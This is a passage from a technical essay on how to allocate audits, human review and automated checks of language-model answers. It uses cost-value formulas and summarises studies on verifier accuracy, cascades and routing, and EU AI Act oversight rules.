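The remedy is to check a random sample of the released answers. If the team audits a fraction *q* of them, it can estimate the total number of errors as

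$$\hat{E}=E_{\text{flagged}}+\frac{E_{\text{audit}}}{q}$$

If the team audits a tenth of the 800 released answers, it would find about four errors in the 80 it checks. Multiplying by ten gives 40 errors among the released answers, and adding the 80 among the flagged answers gives the correct total of 120. When the team refits its threshold, it should also count each audited answer ten times. It can audit some kinds of request more heavily, as long as it divides the errors found in each kind by that kind's sampling rate. The team must pick the answers at random, because a reviewer who picks suspicious ones recreates the original bias.

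Audits need the same sample sizes as calibration. Four errors in 80 answers is an observed rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, a team needs 59 audited answers without an error. A system with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test only 30% of the time. If the team audits 181 answers instead, it can allow up to four errors, and the same system would pass about 70% of the time. The team has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding answers until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence.

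Detecting a serious decline takes far fewer audits than proving that the error rate is low. If the error rate among released answers rose from 2% to 10%, the expected number of errors in a sample of 59 would rise from about one to six. A small weekly audit can therefore detect a serious decline, while a larger one after each change of model, prompt or user group can set the new threshold. Both find only errors that the auditor recognises, so they should use a more thorough check than routine review.

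## How much checking a given risk justifies

Chow's rule compares the loss from a wrong answer with the loss from abstaining, and it assumes that whoever takes over gets the answer right. But a reviewer can miss a mistake, notice it without being able to correct it, or change a right answer to a wrong one. The chance of error is therefore only one of several quantities that determine whether a request is worth checking.

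### The value of one check

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *r* the chance that a check finds the error and repairs it, *L* the loss that the repair avoids, and *c* the cost of the check. Let *s* be the chance that the check spoils a right answer, and *H* the harm when it does. The expected net value of the check is

$$V = p\,r\,L - c - (1-p)\,s\,H$$

*L* should include only losses that would happen without the check. If a compiler would reject faulty code within seconds, a reviewer who finds the fault first prevents very little loss.

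The table applies the formula to three requests, on the assumption that the check never spoils a right answer.

| Request | Chance of error | Chance of repair | Loss avoided | Cost of check | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 35 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 100 | 10 | −5 |
| C | 30% | 80% | 100 | 10 | 14 |

Checking is least worthwhile for request B, even though B is the riskiest. B might be a forecast of how customers will react to a price rise, which no reviewer can verify today. Request A might be a drug dose that a pharmacist can look up in a minute. The dose is probably right, but it is worth checking because an error would be serious and easy to fix.

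Setting *V* to zero gives the chance of error at which a check starts to pay:

$$p^{*}=\frac{c+sH}{rL+sH}$$

The break-even chance of error is 1.1% for A, 12.5% for C and 100% for B, so checking B would bring no net benefit even if the answer were certain to be wrong. If a check always repairs the error and never spoils a right answer, the formula reduces to Chow's threshold. The break-even chance is higher when a check sometimes spoils right answers. For example, if the check on C ruined one right answer in ten, at a harm of 100 each time, its break-even chance would rise to 22% and the value of the check would fall from 14 to 7.

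OpenAI uses almost the same form of formula to decide which findings its automated code reviewer should show to developers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a finding as the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of a person verifying it, minus the chance that it is incorrect times the cost of a false alarm. The formula is applied after the reviewer has run, so the scarce resource is the developer's attention. A comment about a typo in a personal notebook can have negative value even if it is correct.

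For a whole batch, *DATUM* (2026), which tests checks on language models' spatial reasoning, adds up the cost per answer:

$$\text{cost}=k+R\,\frac{n_{\text{flagged}}+n_{\text{undecided}}}{N}+L\,\frac{n_{\text{missed}}}{N}$$

Suppose that 10 of *N* = 100 answers are wrong, an automatic check costs *k* = 0.05 per answer, a human review costs *R* = 1 per answer, and a missed error costs 10. A person reviews every answer that the check flags or can't decide. If the check flags 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones, leaves 5 right ones undecided and misses 2 errors, the average cost per answer is 0.05 for the check, 0.25 for human review and 0.20 for missed errors, or 0.50 in total. Releasing every answer unchecked would cost 1.00 per answer, and so would having a person review every answer, even if that person made no mistakes.

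### When checking should rise with uncertainty

The formula for *V* can also be written as

$$V = p\,(rL+sH)-(c+sH)$$

If everything else stays the same, the value of a check rises linearly with *p*, the chance of error. A team is therefore right to check the riskiest requests first if its requests have similar stakes, its reviewers are about equally good at repairing all of them, and its error signal ranks wrong answers above right ones.

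However, the other quantities can change with the risk. A team with a fixed budget should rank its requests by the value of checking per unit of effort, which is *prL*/*c* when spoiling is negligible. Ranking by uncertainty alone gives the same order as long as *rL*/*c* doesn't fall proportionally faster than *p* rises. If one request is twice as likely to be wrong as another, it should be checked first unless its errors are less than half as likely to be repaired or do less than half as much damage, or it takes more than twice as much effort to check. Smaller differences in these factors can also combine to reverse the order.

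Ranking checks by value per hour can leave time unused when single checks are long. With ten hours available, a six-hour check worth 9 ranks above two five-hour checks worth 7 each, but it leaves too little time for either of them, and together they are worth 14. This rarely matters when each check takes only a small part of the available time.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong solutions that models caught. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models failed it. The result weakens one objection to checking the hardest requests first, which is that their errors are less likely to be caught and repaired.

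The judges rejected more correct solutions on hard problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and their own solutions were wrong more often on harder problems. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A wrongful rejection does harm only if a person or system acts on it, and many systems automatically discard or rewrite whatever the judge rejects.

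Suppose a check costs $2 and repairs half of all errors. Each repair avoids a $100 loss, and each right answer the check spoils causes a $100 loss. On an easy request with a 10% chance of error and a 2% chance that the check spoils a right answer, the check is worth $5 − $2 − $1.80 = $1.20. On a harder request where both chances are 30%, it is worth $15 − $2 − $21 = −$8. The check is slightly useful on the easy request but harmful on the harder one, even though an error is three times as likely there.

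The strength of the model that wrote the solution had a clearer effect on the catch rate. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the mathematical errors that Llama 3.1 8B made, but only 17% of those that Qwen3-32B made. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a stronger model's wrong solution is often coherent throughout. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of an error that would lose $100, a check costs $10, and every caught error gets repaired. On average, the check then produces a net gain of $10.40 at the 68% catch rate and a net loss of $4.90 at the 17% rate. A team that upgrades its model should therefore remeasure both the model's error rate and the share of errors its checks catch.

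When an answer is very likely to be wrong, checking it can be a mistake because discarding it and trying again may take less effort. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that the best policy has two thresholds when a calibrated score is available. The system accepts answers that score above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and runs a resource-intensive check only on those in between. For example, if the loss is 10 for a perfect check, 100 for a released error, and 40 for a discarded right answer, the system should release answers with less than a 10% chance of error, discard those above 75%, and check the rest. If a system can't discard answers, there is no upper limit on the risk that justifies a check.

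A high-risk request may also be hard for the person who takes it over. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking cases by the difference between the expected human error and the expected algorithm error, so that doctors get the cases where they improve most on the algorithm. On photographs of the retina, the error rate was about 5.5% for doctors and about 4% for the algorithm. The best division of cases between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but by less.

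### Reviews that cannot change the decision

A review can improve an estimate without changing what anyone does. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that the expected value of consulting a reviewer equals the loss from keeping the original decision after seeing the reviewer's opinion, averaged over everything the reviewer might say. If no possible opinion would change the decision, the value is zero.

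Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease. A radiologist's reading will raise this to 70% a third of the time and lower it to 10% otherwise. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing the disease, the doctor treats anyone above 50%, so the reading changes the decision a third of the time. If treating a healthy patient is five times as bad, the doctor treats only above 83%, so the patient goes untreated whatever the radiologist reports and the reading has no value. If missing the disease is five times as bad, the threshold is 17%, and the reading changes the decision two-thirds of the time. The three cases differ only in how bad each mistake is, since the model's uncertainty and the radiologist's skill stay the same.

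Shah and colleagues tested this with an image classifier and five radiologists who looked for five conditions on 500 chest X-rays. They compared several ways of choosing which X-rays a radiologist should review, including random choice and three rankings. The uncertainty ranking starts with the X-rays where the classifier's estimate is closest to 50%, and the distance ranking starts with those where it is closest to the treatment threshold. The expected value ranking also uses a prediction of what the radiologist will say. The table gives the gain in points per 1,000 X-rays when radiologists review 10% of them. A right decision earns one point, or five where that kind of decision matters more.

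| Costs of mistakes | Random | Uncertainty | Distance from threshold | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 39.2 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 88.3 |
| Missed disease five times worse | 53.4 | 76.8 | 96.5 | 99.9 |
| False alarm five times worse | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

When both mistakes are equally bad, the treatment threshold is 50%, so ranking cases by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the threshold. When a missed disease is worse, reviewers who go by uncertainty check cases around 50%, although the close decisions are around 17%. Ranking by uncertainty still does better than chance. In the last row, hardly any review changes a decision, and the choice of ranking makes almost no difference.

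The gains would be smaller with a more accurate classifier. When both kinds of mistake were equally bad, even 100 randomly chosen reviews gained 39 points, so the classifier tested must have been wrong very often. The experiment also concerns yes-or-no decisions, and much of what language models write has no decision threshold. It applies most directly when a model's answer is used to choose among a fixed set of actions, such as approving a refund or escalating a complaint.

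### Errors that a reviewer can repair

For text, a larger difficulty is that reviewers can repair some errors much more easily than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by multiplying its risk, repairability and severity, then dividing by the cost of review. This is the formula for the value of a check, rewritten as a ranking and without the term for spoiling.

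Park and colleagues built a test from 120 facts in two public collections, one about company finances and the other about scientific claims. They made 720 answers from these facts, half right and half deliberately wrong. The wrong answers contained five kinds of error, and they assigned each kind a repairability and a severity. They also wrote rules for deciding which errors could be repaired with the available evidence. The last column shows the share of each kind of error that their value ranking left unreviewed in one run, when reviewers could check 20% of the answers.

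| Constructed error | Repairability | Severity | Repairable under the rules | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0 of 120 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 | 100% |

A 20% budget allows 144 reviews, which can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by value left 60.0%, so both were at or near the limit. But after repair, 88.1% of the wrong answers were still uncorrected with the risk ranking (about 43 repairs), compared with 71.6% with the value ranking (about 102 repairs).

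Random selection would have produced about 32 repairs, only 11 fewer than the risk ranking, even though almost every answer the ranking selected was wrong. Most of the reviews went to errors that counted as beyond repair under the rules.

These figures depend heavily on Park and colleagues' choices. They constructed the errors and chose the repairability values, and their repair rules depend on the kind of error, so the test partly builds in the advantage it measures. A person with access to other sources might well correct a wrong conclusion. Small changes to the values can also reverse the result. Repairability is the product of two ratings, one for whether the evidence shows what to correct and one for how clear the correction is. When both ratings rise by 0.2, capped at 1, wrong conclusions score 0.42 × 3 = 1.26 and move ahead of wrong numbers, which score 1.00. The value ranking then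 leaves 0.888 of the wrong answers uncorrected, slightly more than the risk ranking does.

One drawback of the value ranking is that it left more of the severity-weighted wrongness unreviewed than the risk ranking did (0.668 compared with 0.549), because the most severe errors were among the hardest to repair. The opposite policy, ranking known errors by severity alone, left 0.977 of the wrong answers uncorrected. Whether that is a failure depends on what reviewers can do about errors they can't repair. A reviewer who withdraws a wrong conclusion, or warns the user about it, avoids most of the loss without correcting anything, but Park and colleagues' measure doesn't count this.

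### Uncertainty and the cost of the check

The resources needed for checking also vary between requests, and this can distort a ranking by uncertainty. Yang (2026) tested this in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* on 500 short programming tasks (MBPP), where unit tests can check the answers, and 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), where a program can compare the answers with an answer key. The uncertainty signal combined three measures based on token probabilities.

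Yang compared several ways of choosing which answers to check, including the three in the table below. One picks answers at random. Another divides each answer's uncertainty by the estimated effort of checking it and applies a single threshold to the result. The third sorts requests into four classes by estimated effort and gives each class its own threshold. The table shows the hit rate, meaning the share of checks that found an error, when checking is limited to 10% of the effort needed to check every answer.

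| Model and tasks | Random | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 0.242 | 0.524 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 0.605 | 0.848 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 0.551 | 0.636 | 0.671 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | 0.630 | 0.712 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MBPP | 0.513 | 0.511 | 0.592 |

Using uncertainty to choose which answers to check more than doubled the hit rate for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, but was no better than chance for GPT-4o-mini's programs. So the same kind of signal can make targeted checking very worthwhile for one team and useless for another.

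Separate thresholds helped on the programming tasks by moving checks to where errors were more common, as the results for Qwen3-8B at a 20% budget show. Dividing by checking effort favours requests that need less of it, so the single threshold checked 31% of the quarter of answers that took the least effort to check and 15% of the quarter that took the most. But 71% of the answers that took the most effort to check were wrong, compared with 42% of those that took the least. Separate thresholds checked between 19% and 22% of each quarter.

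On mathematics, separate thresholds lowered the hit rate for both models at budgets of 10% and 20%, and raised it slightly at 50%. The effort needed to check an answer was a weaker predictor of Qwen3-8B's errors there. Giving every class its share of checks probably moved some away from answers that the single threshold had correctly selected. Yang proposes trying both methods on part of the data, and using separate thresholds only if they do at least as well and the classes really differ in their error rates and in how informative the signal is. At a 20% budget, this test kept Qwen3-8B's hit rate on mathematics at 0.385, where separate thresholds would have lowered it to 0.308. It also kept most of the gain for Llama 3 8B on programming.

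All three models are small, and they got between 25% and 64% of the tasks wrong. Random checks would find very few errors in a stronger model's answers, so a good signal could improve on them by a much larger factor. But the signal will be worse if the remaining errors are mostly confident ones. The hit rate also doesn't account for severity or repair, so a team that finds many trivial errors will have a high hit rate but may have avoided little loss.

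### Rival policies

A team that can't estimate every term in the formula needs a simpler rule. It can check every request equally, check by stakes, check by uncertainty, or combine these. To compare these rules, suppose a batch of 1,000 requests contains 100 like A, 100 like B, 100 like C and 700 ordinary requests. Each ordinary request has a 2% chance of error, a 90% chance of repair and a loss of 100. The team can run at most 200 checks, at a cost of 10 each. If two requests rank equally under a rule, the team picks between them at random.

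| Policy | Errors reviewed | Errors repaired | Loss avoided | Net of the checks' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal checking | 20 | 9.2 | 1,732 | −268 |
| Stakes | 15 | 9.1 | 4,962 | 2,962 |
| Uncertainty | 80 | 29.0 | 2,900 | 900 |
| Uncertainty × stakes | 55 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Full formula | 35 | 28.5 | 6,900 | 4,900 |

Checking by uncertainty reviews and repairs the most errors, but it avoids less than half as much loss as the full formula because it leaves the A requests unchecked. The batch is invented, and a different mix of requests would change how the methods rank. If all the requests had the same stakes and chance of repair, checking by uncertainty would match the full formula exactly.

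Equal checking comes last here because each check costs 10. If each cost 1, checking any of the 1,000 requests would be worthwhile. Checking them all would avoid a loss of 8,660 for a cost of 1,000, more than any selection of 200 could achieve. OpenAI's practice fits this case, since Trębacz and colleagues report that an automated reviewer reads every proposed code change inside the company. Equal checking also needs no error signal, so a bad signal can't misdirect the checks, and when it covers only a random sample, it also serves as an audit.

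Replacing equal checking with an adaptive rule sometimes helps only a little. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide human labels between tasks to correct an AI system's estimates. Their rule uses incoming labels to determine which tasks need more. It matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison, but only up to 4.5% fewer in another.

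A team that checks by stakes usually knows the stakes before the model answers. Checking by stakes also protects against confident errors. Suppose the model's confidence put the A requests' chance of error at 0.5% instead of the true 5%. The full formula would then value each check on them at 4.5, less than its cost, so the team would leave them all unchecked. It would avoid a loss of only 2,400, by checking the C requests. The stakes rule doesn't use the model's confidence, so the team would still avoid a loss of 4,962 by following it. But the team could also spend its whole budget checking important answers that are almost always right, or checking for severe errors that nobody can repair.

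The law mostly scales checking by stakes. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, requires oversight measures for high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (Springlex's annotated copy, *Article 14 Human oversight*). That corresponds to *p* and *L* together, but for a whole system in its setting. The article doesn't require an organisation to check answers more closely when the system's uncertainty is highest.

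For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. Within this high-stakes class, near-certain and doubtful matches need the same check. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

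None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

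Checking by uncertainty needs the least human judgement, because a program can compute the signal for every answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) found that having people check the disaster-related tweets a model had classified with low confidence produced better final classifications than having them check a random set. A single classification task like this is close to ideal for the policy, because the tweets take similar effort to check and a reviewer can correct any of them by changing a label.

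Most teams would do better with a combined rule. The simplest multiplies uncertainty by stakes, and in the example it avoids 5,000 of loss. This is little better than using stakes alone, because half of the checks go to the B requests, where reviewers can repair only one error in ten. Taking that repair rate into account would avoid another 1,900 of loss. A team can estimate the repair rate for each kind of request by recording how often reviewers corrected something and how often a more thorough audit later confirmed the correction or found an error they had missed.

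Rules that combine more factors also need more estimates, and the mistakes in those estimates multiply. If the chance of error, the chance of repair and the loss could each be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight. A simpler rule may therefore be safer. The team can always check the small class of requests where an error would do the most damage, whatever the model's confidence. It can then rank the rest by uncertainty within groups that reviewers find about equally easy to correct. It should also reserve a few checks for random audits, because the guaranteed checks cover only requests the team already knows are high-stakes.

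## Automated checks of varying depth

An automated check can use a few hundred tokens to look for slips or many thousands to solve the problem again, so an error signal can set the depth of a check as well as whether to run one. To use more computation on a request, a system can sample more answers and take the most common, pass the request to a stronger model, have a model review the answer, or solve the problem again and compare the results.

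### Cascades and adaptive compute

A cascade sends every request to a low-cost model first and moves on to a stronger one only if the answer looks poor. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied cascades to commercial language models, using a small trained model to score the answers. One three-model cascade, with a budget of one-fifth the cost of using GPT-4 alone, accepted an answer from its first model, GPT-J, if the answer scored above 0.96. Later systems used other tests. AutoMix, for example, has the small model verify its own answer before deciding whether to escalate, according to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

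When a cascade escalates a request, the operator pays for both models. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and scoring is free, a cascade that escalates 20% of requests costs 30% as much as using the large model for every request. At 80%, it costs 90% as much. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) makes the same point about small models that often fail on complex tasks. The saving also doesn't measure quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a scorer that accepts nearly everything saves as much money as a good one.

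In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied how much computation a single model used. They sorted competition mathematics problems into five difficulty levels and chose the best method for each. This matched a standard method, sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and used about a quarter of the computation. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems. The saving doesn't include the computation used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

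*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier to set how many answers to sample, from 1 to 16, before a majority vote. With an average budget of three samples, Qwen2.5-7B got 55.4% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 49.1% for a fixed number. This difference overstates the classifier's benefit, because the budget allowed only two samples under the fixed plan, and a majority vote between two answers can't improve on one. A random mix of sample sizes reached 51.5%, so the classifier itself added about four percentage points.

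Sampling and checking can also alternate. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), the system ranks the answers so far using a score that is easy to compute, and decides as it goes whether to draw another answer or run a more demanding but reliable check.

### BudgetVerify

Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, keep the model fixed and vary only the depth of the check. Their system answers questions about company accounts, where one wrong period or denominator can spoil an otherwise sensible answer. After the model has answered, a router picks one of three tiers:

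- **No check.** The system returns the answer as it is.
- **Light check.** The model reviews the answer, keeps it by default and corrects only obvious local faults, such as a miscopied value or arithmetic that doesn't match the stated numbers.
- **Deep check.** The model solves the question again without the first answer in view. An ordinary calculator does the arithmetic, and the system tests whether the numbers appear in the source. It replaces the first answer if the two differ and the new one has support in the source.

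Suppose a question asks what share of this year's revenue came from services, and the model divides by last year's total. The light check would keep the answer because the arithmetic on the stated numbers is correct, while the deep check might use the right total.

The router is a small classifier with about 40 inputs. Some describe the question, such as its length, the number of periods it mentions and words like "ratio" or "growth". Others describe the source, such as the size of its table. Others describe the answer, such as its unit and the model's stated confidence. The most specific inputs flag mismatches, such as a non-percentage answer to a question that asks for a percentage, or a formula with no numbers to put in it. The inputs exclude anything a check would reveal, because a deployed system would have to run the check to get that information.

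To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three tiers on 6,251 questions and recorded whether each final answer was right and how many tokens it took. The label for a question is the tier with the highest value of

$$z_t-\lambda C_t$$

where *z* is 1 if tier *t* ends with a right answer and 0 otherwise, *C* is the tier's total token cost, and *λ* is the price of tokens in units of accuracy. The table works through the rule with invented costs of 1, 1.5 and 3 for the three tiers and *λ* = 0.1. It assumes that no check spoils a right answer and that the deep check fixes everything the light one does.

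| Outcome group | No check | Light check | Deep check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already right | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | No check |
| Fixed by the light check | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Light |
| Fixed only by the deep check | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.70 | Deep |
| Fixed by neither | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.30 | No check |

Raising *λ* shifts the labels toward checks that use fewer tokens. In this example, when *λ* is above 0.5, the label is never the deep check, even when only that check would fix the answer.

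Jenq and Shen tested the system on 1,147 questions from FinQA, a public dataset built from company financial reports. They used three sizes of GPT-5.4 and three Qwen models, and each model checked its own answers. For each model, they trained routers at 26 values of *λ* with four kinds of classifier. TabFM, a model pretrained on data tables, usually did best and a single decision tree did worst.

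The paper plots accuracy against token use but gives no table of values, so the direction of the results is clearer than their size. For all six models, routing was more accurate than no checking and generally more accurate than a light check on everything. It was nearly as accurate as a deep check on everything and used fewer tokens. In some cases it was more accurate, which can happen if the deep check sometimes replaces right answers with wrong ones. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first extra tokens, and further tokens added progressively less.

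The gains may be smaller than they look, for two reasons. First, the published curves show the best of up to 104 routers per model, chosen using the test questions themselves, and an accuracy measured on 1,147 questions has a standard error of more than a percentage point. Second, the test did not compare the routers with a random mix of tiers. Sending a random half of the answers to the deep check would capture about half of its gain for half of its extra tokens, so a router is useful only if it does better than that.

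### Where spending should stop rising

Jenq and Shen also sorted 1,500 training questions into the four outcome groups. GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen model already answered a large share correctly, so routing mainly served to avoid needless checks for them. The smallest Qwen model made far more errors that one of the checks could fix.

These groups are also why the depth of checking shouldn't keep rising with difficulty. The next table uses invented numbers to show how 100 requests at each of three difficulty levels might split among the groups.

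| Requests | Already right | Fixed by light check | Fixed only by deep check | Fixed by neither | Errors a deep check would fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Moderate | 60 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 32 of 40 |
| Very hard | 10 | 3 | 7 | 80 | 10 of 90 |

The very hard requests are more than twice as likely as the moderate ones to get a wrong answer, but a deep check fixes less than a third as many errors among them. The value-of-a-check formula accounts for this through the chance of repair.

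BudgetVerify gives the label "no check" both to questions the model has already answered correctly and to questions whose wrong answers no check can fix. A system that releases every answer labeled "no check" would therefore release these wrong answers along with the correct ones. It needs a separate error signal to tell them apart, so that it can withhold the wrong answers or hand them to a person.

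Routers may be less able to recognise the groups in advance than the FinQA curves suggest. In *RouteAudit*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 480 routers to choose among two or three automated checks on school mathematics problems. At the study's main penalty for running a check, none beat the best fixed choice. Running the same single check on every answer gave an accuracy of about 90%, as high as running all the checks. Even a perfect router would have gained only 1.1 to 1.7 points. The checks drew on the same stored answers and partly on the same model, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The experiment was too small to rule out useful gains, since it had only a 44% chance of detecting a true gain of three points.

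BudgetVerify's tiers differ more, because the deep check adds a fresh solution and a calculator. A team should therefore run every check on a graded sample before it trains a router, and count how often the best check changes from one question to the next. If one check is nearly always best, the team can use that one. The best check may also change over time. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a router that keeps learning from feedback which verifier to use, without difficulty labels.

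### Weak verifiers on hard problems

Deeper checking relies on a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that hard problems mainly make verifiers reject right answers, and that strong models' errors are harder to catch. They also tested how much a stronger verifier helps, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

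Balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. It levelled off at about 0.65 on hard mathematics and hardly rose on hard questions in the other subjects. On hard logic and reading problems, the verifiers did worse than guessing. GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones, or on answers from strong models. In all three cases, filtering out rejected answers raised accuracy by at most 10 points with either verifier. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer verifiers will catch more errors, but they will also be checking answers from newer models.

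The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}$$

where *p* is the share right before the check, *T* is the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and *F* is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The table applies this to two imaginary models. It uses Zhou and colleagues' catch rates of 68% for a weak model's errors and 17% for a strong one's, and sets *T* at 90%.

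| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 60% | 80% |
| Errors the verifier rejects | 68% | 17% |
| Answers accepted | 67% | 89% |
| Right among accepted answers | 81% | 81% |

The check removes the stronger model's advantage in accuracy but not in coverage, because it rejects a third of the weaker model's answers. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with real models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed the 27B version by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterward.

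Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same weakness in software tests. HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks with a few tests each, and an extended version adds many more tests. Iyengar measured how often programs that fail the extended tests pass the original ones. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 models it rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.97). A likely reason is that a weak model's faulty programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only on unusual ones that the original tests leave out. GPT-4o still writes fewer faulty programs, but when one of its programs passes the original tests, that is weaker evidence that any particular fault is absent.

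Reward models, which give each answer a score, showed a milder version of the problem. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, at the level where 90% of its right answers passed. A team can therefore correct a reward model by recalibrating it whenever the answering model changes. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold, so the team has to write more tests.

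### More samples and more judges

A flawed verifier also limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose a system draws *N* answers and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. Iyengar shows that its chance of success on a given problem is

$$S_N=\frac{pT}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr),\qquad s=pT+(1-p)F$$

where *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any one answer. If the model is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, one sample succeeds 27% of the time and four succeed 58% of the time. No number of samples gets above 66%, although 16 samples would almost certainly include a right answer. With enough samples, Llama 3 8B found at least one right answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but a majority vote picked the right one only about 43% of the time.

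Adding judges (language models that assess whether an answer is right) would raise that ceiling if their mistakes were independent. But a majority vote amplifies any tendency that most judges share. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are plausible, and each judge has a 75% chance of accepting them. For the other 40%, the chance is only 5%. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because it always accepts the plausible ones and rejects the rest.

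Iyengar tested this with eight real judges, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such calls. On a mathematics set, the majority vote accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for the single call, and 95.5% of the right answers, compared with 93.1%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than the single call and slightly more right ones. With 64 sampled answers, it raised the final success rate by 4.8 points.

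On the mathematics set, final success changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the main loss was the money spent on judges that added nothing. But the two sets needed opposite policies, and nobody could have told which policy to use from the number of judges alone. Iyengar proposes a pilot in which the team grades some answers, measures how often the judges are wrong together, and uses the results to divide its budget between samples and checks. On tasks outside the pilot, the best versions of this method came within 0.65 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

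### Tests and proofs

Executable tests and formal proofs avoid the shared blind spots of judges, because a computer runs the program or checks the logic mechanically. They leave different things unchecked. A test covers only the inputs that someone chose, so a sorting program that wrongly drops repeated items will pass any test whose list has no repeats.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, for every possible input. Another program checks each line of the proof. The specification can still be wrong. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even Khaitan and colleagues' list of open conjectures included some with faulty statements.

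When a proof is available, checking the argument takes little human effort, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the proved statement matches what the user wanted. People should review that match more closely when the stakes are higher or the request is vaguer, and the model's confidence in its proof has little bearing on how much review is needed. But most requests, such as those for a summary or advice, have no specification to prove an answer against.

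### Long agent tasks

Small error rates add up when an agent, a model that works through a task by a series of actions, has to get every step right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently, and any error ruins the task, 50 steps succeed with probability

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$$

To reach 95% over 50 steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

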